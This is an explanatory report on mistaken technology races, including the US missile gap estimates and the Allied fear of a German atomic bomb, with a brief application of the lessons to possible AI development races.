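# Mistaken technology races: cases in which a false belief about a rival sped up development

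## What it means to be wrong about a race

In a mistaken technology race, a government or a group of scientists speeds up work on a technology because of a false belief about a rival. In late 1957, for example, US Air Force intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, land-based missiles able to reach another continent) in 1960. By the end of 1960, it had deployed two. Both figures come from *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, an Arms Control Association article by Greg Thielmann, a former US Foreign Service officer. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a CIA history, puts the number of Soviet launchers in mid-1960 at four, which is also far below 500.

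People use the word "race" to mean either that two parties are working towards the same capability or that one party believes, perhaps wrongly, that they are. In this report, a race belief is an actor's belief that a rival is pursuing the same capability and may get it first. A sprint is a programme that receives exceptional money, people and priority so that it will finish early. A mistaken race is a speed-up caused by a race belief that was false when the actor first acted on it, or that the actor kept acting on after it became false.

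Calling a race mistaken means only that the belief about the rival was false; the technology that came out of it may still be useful. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, uses the phrase "mistaken sprints" for much the same thing, and includes the caution that some sprints are not mistaken and that some mistaken ones do no harm.

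### Four tests

Stories about needless races often rest on a loose comparison between what people feared and what historians later found. Four tests make the comparison stricter:

1. A documented race belief. Somebody with influence over the programme recorded at the time that a rival was working on the capability and might get there first.
2. The rival's true state at that date, as far as archives, later intelligence or the rival's own scientists have revealed it.
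3. A measurable speed-up: more money, more staff, an earlier deadline, a skipped stage of testing.
4. Evidence that the belief caused the speed-up.

The date of the evidence matters in every case. A scientist's memoir written twenty years later is weaker evidence of belief than a memorandum from the week of the decision, because the scientist knew the outcome when writing the memoir. The size of a speed-up is usually the easiest part to establish. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, took 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product in 1944, according to the Bulletin, and nobody disputes that it was rushed.

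Cause is much harder to establish, because it depends on what the actor would have done had it known the truth, and the archives seldom settle that outright. Suppose a government has already decided to build a weapon and then cites a rival's programme to win over its legislature. Even if its belief about the rival is documented and false, and the legislature funds the weapon, the belief did not cause the programme. Weapons programmes also have their own momentum. Gray (1982) argued in *Understanding the Arms Race* that inertia and a distinctive bureaucratic politics largely drove Soviet defence programmes, and that they followed the five-year cycle of the planned economy instead of answering each American weapon in turn. If Gray is right, an observer who infers that two countries are reacting to each other because both are building missiles in the same decade may be wrong about both.

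### Existence errors and pace errors

A belief about a rival can be false in two ways. In an existence error, the actor believes that a rival has a serious programme when it has none. In a pace error, the actor is right that the programme exists but wrong about its size, speed or quality.

The missile forecast of 1957 was a pace error. The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM that August and launched two satellites by November, but it did not have a large force of missiles ready to fire, and would not for several years. The German atomic bomb comes closer to an existence error, at least from June 1942, when, on the Bulletin's account, Hitler decided against an all-out effort to build one. German physicists kept working, so the classification depends on what counts as "serious", and reasonable people could classify the case either way.

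Correcting a pace error and correcting an existence error require different evidence. For a pace error, an intelligence service has to count test flights, factories and launch sites. For an existence error, it has to show that something is absent, and a rival's secrecy can defeat almost any search. The same difficulty can also arise with a pace error. A 1968 internal review, which the agency later filed as CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), records that analysts had found no firm evidence of deployed Soviet missiles and had concluded that this could not count as evidence that none existed. The inference was sound, given how little of the Soviet Union they could watch, but it meant that finding no missiles could not lower the estimate.

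A belief can change from false to true without anyone revising it. Parkinson and Potter give the number of Soviet ICBM launchers as 4 in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 and 91 in mid-1963. A later American estimate, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, put the figure for mid-1964 at 205 to 235. The claim that the Soviet Union had hundreds of ICBMs was badly wrong in 1961 but roughly right three years later. A belief can also go out of date. An American who feared a German sprint for the atomic bomb in the spring of 1942 feared something Berlin had not yet ruled out, but by that summer it had. A belief about a race should therefore be judged against the facts at the date it refers to.

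### What a rival could do and what it probably will do

For American cases after 1950, the best record of beliefs about a rival is usually the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed written judgement of the US intelligence agencies on a question. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes NIEs as the highest and most formal level of strategic analysis the agencies produce. NIEs are forward-looking and cover only foreign developments, so they do not compare a rival's forces with American ones. Anyone who spoke of a "gap" in the 1950s had to make that comparison separately.

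In those years the Board of National Estimates, which worked for the Director of Central Intelligence, drafted each NIE from contributions by all the agencies. A committee of agency heads then reviewed the text, and any member could record a dissent in it. An NIE is therefore good evidence for the test of belief, because it is dated and records disagreement. But CIA's *Accuracy of Intel Estimates*, written after nearly twenty years of NIEs, estimates that they contained at least 25,000 separate judgements, many of them hedged, and gives up the attempt to score them. Saying that an NIE was wrong therefore means little unless one specifies which statement in it was wrong.

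The most important distinction is between a worst-case estimate, which gives the most a rival could do, and a probable estimate, which gives what the rival is likely to do. The agencies knew the difference well, and the title of a March 1957 National Intelligence Estimate, *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field*, separates the two. But they are easy to confuse when a number is quoted out of context.

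The figure of 500 missiles shows how an estimate of capacity can be mistaken for a forecast. In December 1957, the Air Force and other intelligence agencies jointly wrote, in CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), that they expected the Soviet Union to have its first ten ICBMs between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They judged that production, launch sites and crew training could probably proceed fast enough to give it 100 about a year after that, and 500 after two or at most three years. In a footnote, they described 500 as an arbitrary definition of a "substantial" force. But they also wrote that they believed Moscow would seek such a force as rapidly as possible, so readers had some reason to take 500 as a forecast.

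Thielmann, in the Arms Control Association article, traces much of the public alarm to comparisons between the number of missiles the Soviet Union could deploy and the number the United States planned to deploy. The most one side could deploy will nearly always exceed what the other plans to deploy, even when the two programmes are identical. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates did not tell Congress until January 1960 that the figures now described a probable Soviet programme rather than a theoretical capability.

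Estimating the probable build-up rather than the worst case was a better method, but it still produced numbers that were far too high. According to the CIA review, the first such estimate, in February 1960, gave 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. The true figure was four, so even the low end was 35 times the actual number. Worst-case estimates are useful to a planner who must protect bombers on the ground and wants to know the most that could hit them. They mislead chiefly when readers treat them as predictions, whereas an estimate of the probable build-up is meant as a prediction and can be wrong even when readers interpret it correctly.

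### False in hindsight, reasonable at the time

People can hold a false belief about a rival without being careless, because the belief may be reasonable given the evidence they have. According to the Bulletin article, the fear of a German bomb was mistaken, but the scientists who pressed for an American programme in 1942 were "surely right" to do so, given how little they knew. In *What was the Missile Gap?*, the CIA likewise calls its old missile estimates "reasonable, although erroneous".

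The CIA is judging its own work there, so an outsider would want firmer evidence, such as what analysts said privately about their confidence. In an unpublished briefing note of February 1961, preserved in the CIA file, Sherman Kent, who chaired the Board of National Estimates, wrote that the agencies stood on fairly firm ground about Soviet missile tests but on "very different ground" about production and deployment. The evidence on those was so fragmentary that the agencies would have preferred to give no numbers, but they gave them because the threat was too important to pass over. Whether the estimate was reasonable therefore depends partly on whether its readers learned how weak the evidence behind its numbers was.

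Dissent is another source of evidence about whether a false belief was reasonable. The intelligence agencies shared their evidence, yet the Air Force member often arrived at higher figures than the Director of Central Intelligence, and the Army member at lower ones. A lower figure shows that the evidence allowed it, but not that the majority was unreasonable to choose another. Dissenters have institutional interests too. Still, a false belief is easier to forgive if nobody with access to the evidence disputed it than if several people did, for reasons that turned out to be correct.

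A fear that was reasonable at the start of a programme can also lose its supporting evidence while the programme is still running, and the people in charge may not reassess it. For this reason, the definition of a mistaken race includes beliefs still held after they stopped being true. The falsity of a belief does not settle the separate question of whether an actor that knows its information is poor should race anyway.

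### The security dilemma

States can arm against each other even when neither side is wrong about the facts. The standard explanation is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, traced it to the lack of any authority above the competing groups. Each group must protect itself, so it gathers power. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, and the cycle repeats.

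Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but Britain before the First World War could not protect itself without threatening other countries. It needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever the British intended.

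Jervis also reprinted an unusually frank British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built and Russia did not, Britain would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would waste a lot of money, but Britain would at least be no worse off. The author concluded that Britain should build. As Jervis pointed out, the memorandum omits the possibility that neither side builds. Its argument also relies only on Russia's ability to build, with no estimate of what Russia was doing.

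A mistaken race differs from a pure security dilemma, in which each side may see the other's forces accurately and still end up poorer and no safer. In a mistaken race at least one side has the facts wrong, and better information could in principle have spared it the expense. Each can also contribute to the other. A state racing against an imaginary programme may frighten its rival into starting a real one. Jervis held that leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, which can differ from their actual situation, and a state already disposed to see a threat will read ambiguous evidence as one.

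Scholars disagree about how much room the security dilemma leaves for restraint. Jervis thought that it weakens when defence is easier than attack, and when a state could survive being cheated. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, finds that great powers are always subject to it and that it almost always makes them compete. If he is right, states will seldom be wrong to suspect that a rival great power is competing. Their mistakes will be about the details, such as which technology the rival has chosen and how fast it is moving.

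### What scholars mean by an arms race

"Arms race" has a narrower meaning in political science than in newspapers. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) sets out Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires two or more nations with roughly comparable capabilities and closely entangled foreign and defence policies. Their military spending must grow abnormally fast at the same time, and the growth must come from competition between them rather than from domestic causes. Wallace took 4 to 5 percent a year, after inflation, as the normal rate, which doubles a military budget in 14 to 18 years. In an arms race, spending grows by more than 10 percent a year, and sometimes by 20 to 25 percent. A budget doubles in about seven years at 10 percent and in about three at 25 percent.

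Other scholars set different thresholds or none, although Scharre notes that rapid growth above normal levels is a common criterion. Gray questioned the concept itself, writing that states that might fight each other naturally watch each other and arm, and that an "arms race" may be mainly a metaphor for ordinary defence preparation. But later in the same essay he declared that there was unquestionably an arms race, in which the Soviet Union had been running while the United States jogged.

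Wallace's requirement that competition drive the growth is close to the test of cause, but the rest of his definition fits mistaken races poorly. It requires abnormal growth on both sides, whereas in a mistaken race only one side may be racing. It also measures whole military budgets, where a rush to develop a single technology may not show up, and it leaves out civilian technology. An episode can therefore be a mistaken race without being an arms race in the scholarly sense.

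### Missing a real race

The opposite pace error is to believe that no rival is close when one is. Ryan and Keeley write in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* that the Soviet Union acquired atomic weapons "unexpectedly quickly", by 1949.

Albert Wohlstetter (1974), an American nuclear strategist, thought underestimating a rival was the more persistent mistake in the missile competition. He argued that the United States overestimated Soviet deployments for about three years, then systematically underestimated them for far longer, even as the belief that Americans always exaggerate grew stronger. His complaint is relevant to any collection of mistaken races. Such a collection includes only cases in which somebody overestimated a rival, so however many there are, the cases cannot show how often such fears are wrong. To find that out, one would also have to count the fears that proved correct and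 the rivals whom nobody feared enough.

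## Three views of how far race fears can be trusted

Writers who study the missile gap and the race for the atomic bomb mostly agree on the facts but draw different lessons. Some, including Daniel Ellsberg, think that governments repeatedly imagine races and do serious harm by competing in them. Others, including Albert Wohlstetter, think that overlooking a real competitor is the more common or more harmful mistake. Still others, such as Fred Kaplan and Desmond Ball, look for causes at home, among the armed services, firms and politicians who wanted a weapon and talked of a race to get it.

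### Imagined races

Ellsberg spent the summer of 1958 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, working on how to deter a Soviet surprise attack. In *The Doomsday Machine*, a 2017 memoir quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, he recalled the conviction that Americans, who had earlier raced Hitler's Germany, "were again in a desperate race with a powerful, totalitarian opponent". A 1961 intelligence estimate then put the number of Soviet ICBMs at only four. Ellsberg concluded that the Soviet Union could have built many more in the few years when a surprise missile attack might have disarmed the United States, but had chosen not to. He began to doubt that Soviet leaders were bent on world conquest at all. He later wrote that by working so hard on an illusory threat, he and his colleagues had distracted themselves and others from the real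 danger, both superpowers' pursuit of nuclear weapons, and had made that danger worse.

In their Bulletin article, Christian Ruhl and Haydn Belfield make the same case about harm. They argue that the American rush to build ICBMs hastened the day when a president would have only minutes to decide how to respond to an apparent attack. They borrow the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that is "poorly matched to its security environment". They object to alarm that goes beyond the evidence, and they want governments to collect more intelligence on rivals.

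Herbert York had directed a nuclear weapons laboratory and served as chief scientist of the Pentagon's advanced research agency before he wrote *Race to Oblivion* (1970). He argued that unilateral American decisions had "set the rate and scale for most of the individual steps" in the arms race. Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone quote this line in a reply published with Wohlstetter's *Rivals, But No "Race"*. York put much of the blame on "technological exuberance", which in his view had overwhelmed the other considerations that should shape national policy. On this account, Americans often developed new weapons first because their engineers were able to, and fear of the Soviet Union was only part of the reason.

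### Why estimates might run too high

If errors about rivals were random, people would overestimate their rivals about as often as they underestimated them. Those who worry about imagined races give several reasons to expect overestimates to be more common.

Worst-case planning can inflate a threat twice. Wohlstetter disputed this argument but summarised it fairly: planners expect the rival to build more than it will, then design their own forces to beat a threat even larger than the one they expect, and by the time they discover the error they have committed the money. Worst-case planning continued after the Cold War. Thielmann, in the Arms Control Association article, describes a 1998 commission under Donald Rumsfeld which concluded that several emerging missile states could develop and deploy ICBMs within five years. A National Intelligence Estimate the next year also included a judgement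 of what was most likely, but it gave more prominence to what Iran could do.

Some of the people who make the estimates benefit from alarming ones. Kaplan, a journalist who has written a history of American nuclear strategy, said at the JFK Library's public forum *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that the more bombers and missiles the Air Force could attribute to the Soviet side, the more American ones it could ask for. Thielmann adds that when the government needs to assess a foreign missile defence, it often hires a private company that could later win the contract to build weapons against it. He concedes that motives are hard to establish, and an estimator who gains from a high figure may sincerely believe it.

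Rivals may exaggerate too. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. When his son asked why, he answered that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power. He may have been able to check whether the bluff was working. The historian John Prados told the JFK Library forum that Soviet intelligence had recruited an American officer on the staff of the Joint Chiefs who could read the National Intelligence Estimates. A weak state has good reason to bluff if it fears that a stronger one will exploit its weakness, and some technologies make bluffing easy. Ruhl and Belfield cite Missy Cummings, an AI expert, who warns that a state can fake advances in AI fairly cheaply, luring others into spending heavily on capabilities that may be unachievable.

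Calling a bluff is also politically risky. Tim Naftali, a historian of Soviet policy under Khrushchev, asked the forum how a president could survive saying, without good intelligence, that an adversary was bluffing. He summarised an argument that American analysts heard at the time: the Soviets hate us, they will work around the clock to build as many missiles as they can, and you cannot prove that they can't. Politburo records opened since then show Soviet leaders discussing whether to add a fifth or sixth floor to apartment blocks, and worrying about collapsing balconies. Analysts who thought only about the threat could easily forget that a rival had other uses for its money.

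A related mistake is mirror-imaging, or filling gaps in one's knowledge of a rival by assuming that it acts as one would oneself. Wohlstetter gives an example in *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?* Americans expected Moscow to give priority to missiles that could reach the United States, but it favored shorter-range missiles that could reach western Europe. American forecasts for 1963 therefore overestimated the number of Soviet ICBMs and underestimated the number of shorter-range missiles, and the two errors roughly cancelled out.

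Secrecy can keep people from correcting any of these mistakes. According to the Bulletin, officials sidelined Army and Navy dissent about the missile gap and kept the true state of Soviet forces secret for years. Ellsberg came to blame his security clearances for his mistake. He had trusted the alarming estimates partly because they were highly classified, and outsiders who might have questioned them could not see them.

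### Belfield's recommendations

In 2022, Belfield drew on this history to advise people working on artificial intelligence. He feared that they might one day press for a national sprint because they believed China was about to get there first.

His first recommendation is that people should be highly confident a rival is sprinting before they advocate or join a sprint themselves. Besides using spies, he suggests watching whether leading researchers abroad stop publishing, where large computing facilities are and who is using them, and what governments are spending.

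Belfield also advises caution when somebody insists on secrecy. Secrecy is sometimes justified because it can keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, but it can also prevent the people working on a programme from learning that they have no competitor. Fear of losing a security clearance, and with it a career, makes people conform. He adds, following Ellsberg, that the glamour of joining a small circle with secret knowledge can cloud judgement.

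Finally, he urges scientists not to give up their power easily. A sprint needs them to argue for it and to do the work, so they may have more influence over whether it happens than they realise. He cites AI researchers' opposition to lethal autonomous weapons, which he says has meaningfully slowed American work on such weapons.

The advice about confidence is the most demanding. A rival's secret programme may leave few traces, so a government that waits until it is sure may wait too long. Belfield's standard makes sense if a needless sprint is at least as bad as a necessary one started late, but his critics doubt that it is.

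### Missed competitors

Wohlstetter argued against the idea that American officials always exaggerate, mainly by comparing 51 official predictions with what the Soviet Union later deployed. His own position was milder than his polemic. He thought officials sometimes guess too high, sometimes too low, and sometimes correctly. Halperin and Stone answered that he was attacking a straw man, since no serious analyst thought overestimation was invariable. They pointed out that York's sentence about American decisions did not contain the word "invariably", although a very similar sentence that Wohlstetter quoted without a citation did.

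His explanation of why estimates run low holds up better than his account of his opponents. He argued that when an error becomes public, the people who made it are embarrassed and tend to swing to the opposite extreme, and that the missile gap was itself such a swing. In 1957 American officials learned in secret that the first Soviet ICBM test had come sooner than they expected, and Sputnik then made the mistake public. When their fears of a missile gap proved false, they were embarrassed again and swung back toward low estimates.

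Wohlstetter's other explanation is that Americans assumed the Soviet Union wanted only as many missiles as they thought it needed. Many American strategists believed that being able to destroy a few cities was enough to deter an attack, and some thought this required about 200 missiles. The Soviet Union had about that many in 1964 and 1965, and many people concluded that it would stay at that level. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in April 1965 that there was no sign the Soviet Union was trying to build a strategic force as large as America's. In January 1968 the Pentagon reported that the number of Soviet launchers had grown from 340 to 720 in a year, but it still predicted a slowdown. Newspapers and unnamed officials later took pauses in construction as signs that the build-up was ending, though winter weather or preparation for a newer missile may have caused them.

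Gray thought that all sides of the American debate made the mistake of projecting their own ideas onto Moscow. In his view, the Soviet leadership could never be satisfied that it had enough military power, and he quoted another analyst's half-serious suggestion that its measure of sufficiency was "too much is not enough". But he also warned against assuming that it was deliberately pursuing superiority, since its steady production might be only inertia. The United States, by contrast, increased its efforts after shocks such as the invasion of South Korea in 1950, the missile gap and the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and relaxed them in between. If this is right, a history of American false alarms will leave out the long periods of complacency between them.

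Alarm does not always lead to action, either. Wohlstetter pointed out that overstating a threat may discourage a response by making it look futile. McNamara opposed a large missile defence of American cities, arguing that the Soviet Union had, or could build, enough missiles to overwhelm it. A low estimate can instead encourage a response. In the early 1950s, the studies behind a vast American air-defence programme assumed that the country would not face ICBMs until the late 1960s and that hydrogen bombs would matter little. A more accurate forecast might have made the programme look pointless.

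Wohlstetter made a similar point about cost. In a 1958 study's scenario, the Soviet Union might need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and the West might then build half a million to destroy those. Wohlstetter noted that half a million missiles, at the going price, would have cost more than the entire American national product, and that any government would have stopped long before then.

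The American overestimate of Soviet missile defences has been interpreted in two ways. Paul Nitze, a former senior Pentagon official, recalled that in the early 1960s Americans expected some 2,000 long-range interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 the Soviet Union had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones designed for missile defence. The United States had by then given its missiles multiple warheads, partly to get through the defences it expected. Halperin and Stone saw this as a clear case of an overestimate that justified new weapons. According to Nitze, however, Soviet designers had tested a system against missiles and stopped developing it for that purpose when they saw that it could not cope with the new American warheads. If he was right, the forecast was wrong partly because the United States acted on it.

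Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, extend Wohlstetter's and Gray's argument to the present. They dispute the claim that American weapons programmes provoke rivals and that American restraint would calm them. They found no case in which a rival matched American restraint, and several in which a rival took advantage of it. They write that Soviet offensive nuclear forces grew most after the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official under Ronald Reagan, told them that McNamara's decision to stop at 1,000 silos for Minuteman, the main American ICBM, gave Soviet planners a fixed number of targets to plan against. They also quote Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build".

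They do not claim that the two sides ignored each other. Their evidence mainly concerns whether the United States led the competition, not whether Americans judged their rival correctly. Americans can overestimate how fast a rival is building even if the rival is building for its own reasons. Their interviewees all agreed, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because many were former officials who had helped make the disputed policies.

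### Race talk as a way to get the weapon

Neither Ellsberg nor Wohlstetter gives much weight to the possibility that a country would have built the same weapons whatever it believed about its rival. Les Aspin, then a congressman, gave it more, saying in 1974 that the real competition in the Defense Department was between the Army and the Navy, and between offence and defence, and never with the Soviet Union. Desmond Ball, in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), made a more careful version of this case about the missile build-up under President Kennedy. He questioned the official justification and pointed to bargaining between government departments, political pressures and programmes left over from the Eisenhower years, as well as the limits of intelligence.

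One of this school's best examples comes from Gray, who does not support it. President Carter planned to build 200 of a new ICBM, the MX, and move them among 4,600 shelters. The figure of 200 was a compromise between the Air Force and a senator who opposed any force large enough to look like a threat to Soviet missile silos. The Soviet threat helped justify building the MX, but it did not determine how many were planned.

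Kaplan described a similar case to the forum. In 1956, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 500 long-range bombers by 1961. CIA economists then showed that it could not be producing nearly that many. Analysts who had expected the bombers concluded that Moscow must have chosen to build missiles instead, and they kept the number at 500. Since they used the same number for both weapons, they probably had little evidence about either.

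But Kaplan thought self-interest explained only part of the missile gap. The CIA had no budget to gain from a high figure, yet its analysts were afraid to say that the Soviets might have only a dozen missiles, so they said 40 or 50. Almost everyone in the intelligence agencies sincerely believed that Moscow wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a first strike, which a dozen missiles could not do. To accept so low a figure, they would have had to rethink Soviet aims.

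Self-interest can also push estimates down. Ellsberg told The Real News Network that his Air Force colleagues suspected the Army and Navy of giving low figures for Soviet missiles to limit the Air Force's budget. If they were right, the Army and Navy were no more disinterested than the Air Force, even though their estimates were closer to the truth. An interest in the answer is a reason to check an estimate, but it does not show whether the estimate is too high or too low.

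The motives of politicians are just as hard to establish. Halperin and Stone argued that officials can make a small threat look large by releasing selected secrets, whatever the classified estimates say, so public fear may differ from what the government believes. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day rejects the common story that Kennedy did not learn of the lower estimates until he took office, but having access to them does not prove that he believed them. After the election, McNamara told Kennedy in a secretly recorded conversation that "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon" had created the myth. Kennedy joked that he, a patriotic and misguided man, had helped to spread it.

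Wohlstetter accepted that bureaucratic interests matter, but he denied that they explain a race. Other departments compete for the same money, and some officials are employed to cut budgets. Bureaucracies are also better known for resisting change than for rushing into it. This is a good objection to the idea that rivalry between services must keep driving spending up, but it leaves open whether a service might use public alarm to get a particular weapon it already wanted.

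### Where they part

Archives and later intelligence can often show whether the rival was racing. If it was, the argument about imagined races fails in that case. The comparison has to cover the right weapons, though, because a state that is building few missiles able to reach one country may be building many to aim at another.

Timing is useful evidence of whether the belief caused the speed-up. If a military service had drawn up its plans before the alarm began, the alarm did not produce the plans, though it may still have produced the money to carry them out. A weapon can need both a service that wants it and a legislature frightened enough to pay for it, and then it is pointless to ask which was the real cause.

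People who raced only because they feared a competitor should slow down when they learn that there is none. If they carry on, domestic interests become a more likely explanation, although the programme may also have acquired a new purpose or gone too far to cancel cheaply. Wohlstetter thought claims of unstoppable momentum were exaggerated, because American spending on strategic forces fell by almost two-thirds from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. But the number of missiles can grow while spending falls, so the decline does not show that the missile programme responded to the truth about the rival.

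A critic can fairly object that Belfield selected cases in which the fear had proved false, so they can't show how often such beliefs are right. Wohlstetter's count is more systematic, but it covers forecasts of one country's missiles and bombers over about a decade.

Joseph Alsop, the newspaper columnist who said he had invented the phrase "missile gap", admitted in 1974 that the gap had never existed. He still thought Eisenhower had been "fecklessly, even wickedly wrong" not to insure the country against it, as a prudent householder insures against a fire that will probably never happen. Someone who accepts that argument can agree with Ellsberg about how many missiles the Soviet Union had and still conclude that the United States should have built more of its own.

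## The atomic bomb and the German project

Belfield's first example of a mistaken race is the American effort to build an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany did. Germany had a military project on nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms that gives the bomb its energy, but from the winter of 1941–42 German officials kept it at laboratory scale. American investigators concluded only in late 1944 that no German bomb was on the way.

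### A shared start

In January 1939 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported that they had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element about half its size. Lise Meitner, a former colleague who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch realised that the uranium nucleus had split in two.

Anyone could read the paper, and physicists on both sides of the coming war went to their governments independently, according to the biographical essay *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*. Enrico Fermi and George Pegram approached the US Navy. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor programmes, reports that Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office on 24 April 1939 about the prospect of very powerful explosives.

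On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd had helped write. It warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs, and said that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. The letter documents a tentative belief that Germany might be working towards a bomb, and that belief was close to the truth. Within weeks German Army Ordnance, the office that developed the army's weapons, had a fission programme under the physicist Kurt Diebner. The historian Mark Walker describes in *Eine Waffenschmiede?* (2005) how Army Ordnance took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin and brought in Werner Heisenberg, probably the leading theoretical physicist still in Germany.

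The Germans soon identified both routes to a bomb. Heisenberg reported in December 1939 that nearly pure uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would make an explosive many times stronger than any in use. In July 1940 his colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker reported that a reactor would turn some ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, which would also serve as an explosive. He applied for a patent on the process in 1941.

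Britain had meanwhile gone further. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees from the Nazis, wrote a memorandum in Birmingham on how a uranium-235 bomb would work. It led the British government to set up the MAUD committee, which reported in mid-1941. In May 1941 an American committee under the physicist Arthur Compton was still describing a bomb that relied on slow neutrons, although a practical one needs fast neutrons. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme on 9 October 1941.

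Scholars disagree about how far apart the German and Allied projects were by the summer of 1942. Walker (2024), in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, argues that neither Heisenberg nor anyone in Britain or the United States had a comprehensive grasp of bomb physics by then. The physicist Cameron Reed (2025) rejects this in his review of the book, *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*. He points out that the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, the MAUD report and an American report of November 1941 all dealt with questions such as how much uranium a bomb needs, how large the explosion would be and how to set it off.

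The documents support Reed. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) have since argued that the greatest single obstacle to a German bomb was the lack of any German counterpart to the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. In their account, officials could not commit large resources to a weapon that nobody had properly described to them.

### Who decided against a German bomb

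Historians date the German decision against a bomb to December 1941 and attribute it to army officials, although popular accounts, including the Bulletin article, say that Hitler made it in June 1942. On 5 December, with the war in Russia straining the economy, Erich Schumann, the head of research at Army Ordnance, wrote to the institutes working on uranium that their work was justified only if it was certain to find an application in the foreseeable future. At a conference on 16 December, the army decided to cut its funding sharply and hand the project back to the Reich Research Council, a civilian body.

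That winter Army Ordnance also asked its scientists, for the first time, when it could expect nuclear weapons. They replied that a bomb was possible in principle but would take great resources and would not be ready soon. According to PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb*, Army Ordnance concluded that the work was worth continuing in the laboratory but did not justify a move to industrial scale.

The German army's review of February 1942 shows that there was little work on a bomb to expand. Popp and colleagues found that its introduction and conclusion praise plutonium as an explosive, but its technical chapters, based on 140 secret reports, record no work towards producing any. The review put a working reactor first among future tasks, followed by uses such as ship propulsion. It also listed a nuclear explosive, but said that nobody could yet assess the prospects reliably.

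Accounts of what followed differ. According to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*, the idea of a bomb came to an end at a meeting in June 1942, where Heisenberg expressed scepticism to a military delegation. German History in Documents and Images' *Heimlich aufgezeichnete Unterhaltungen deutscher Kernphysiker auf Farm Hall* adds that the scientists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that with existing resources they could not build a bomb in less than three to five years. It also says that Germany dropped the project.

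But the project continued, with more money. According to Walker, the scientists stood to lose their exemptions from service at the front, so they began to "sell" their research. They did not promise a bomb, but they stressed how powerful one would be and warned that the Americans, who had far greater resources, were apparently working on it. Speer then decided to support the work generously, according to the chapter summary of *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*. The work he supported was research on a reactor. The German scientists had thus used the belief that a rival was working on a bomb to get funds, and that belief was true.

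Army Ordnance was therefore mainly responsible for the decision not to attempt a bomb, which it made some months before Speer met the physicists. Popp and his co-authors doubt there was much of a decision, arguing that Army Ordnance never seriously considered a weapons programme. If they are right, Hitler had no proposal to reject.

Historians disagree about whether the Allies were wrong about the existence of a German bomb programme or only about its pace. Popp and colleagues argue that Germany never started one, so anyone who believed in it was wrong from the beginning. Walker thinks the answer depends on what counts as trying to build a bomb. The state never made the industrial effort that a bomb required, but in his view the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. On his account, Germany had a serious project at first, and the Allies overestimated its size and speed.

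According to PBS, a small group under Diebner built and tested some kind of nuclear device in the last months of the war. It was at best far weaker than the bombs dropped on Japan, and it is unclear whether any nuclear reaction took place. Popp and colleagues dismiss the designs in question as physically impossible. Even if PBS is right, the device was a desperate improvisation, very different from the programme the Allies had feared.

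### Time, materials and manpower

Before the winter of 1941–42, Germany was winning quickly and did not seem to need a new kind of weapon. Afterwards it needed one badly, but a bomb would have come too late. In both periods, the Germans had sensible reasons of timing to decide against a large programme.

Popp and colleagues give figures that show how much the two programmes differed in scale. The heavy water in the table is water made with a heavier form of hydrogen, which German reactor designs used to slow neutrons. Cyclotrons are the particle accelerators in which American scientists made the first traces of plutonium.

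| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $2 billion | about 10 million marks ($4 million at the 1940 exchange rate) |
| Uranium metal | 100,000 kg in one reactor at Oak Ridge | about 13,700 kg produced in the whole war |
| Heavy water | about 20,500 kg produced by September 1945 | about 1,400 kg in Heisenberg's last reactor experiment |
| Cyclotrons running in 1939 | 9 | none, apart from a very small accelerator in Bonn |

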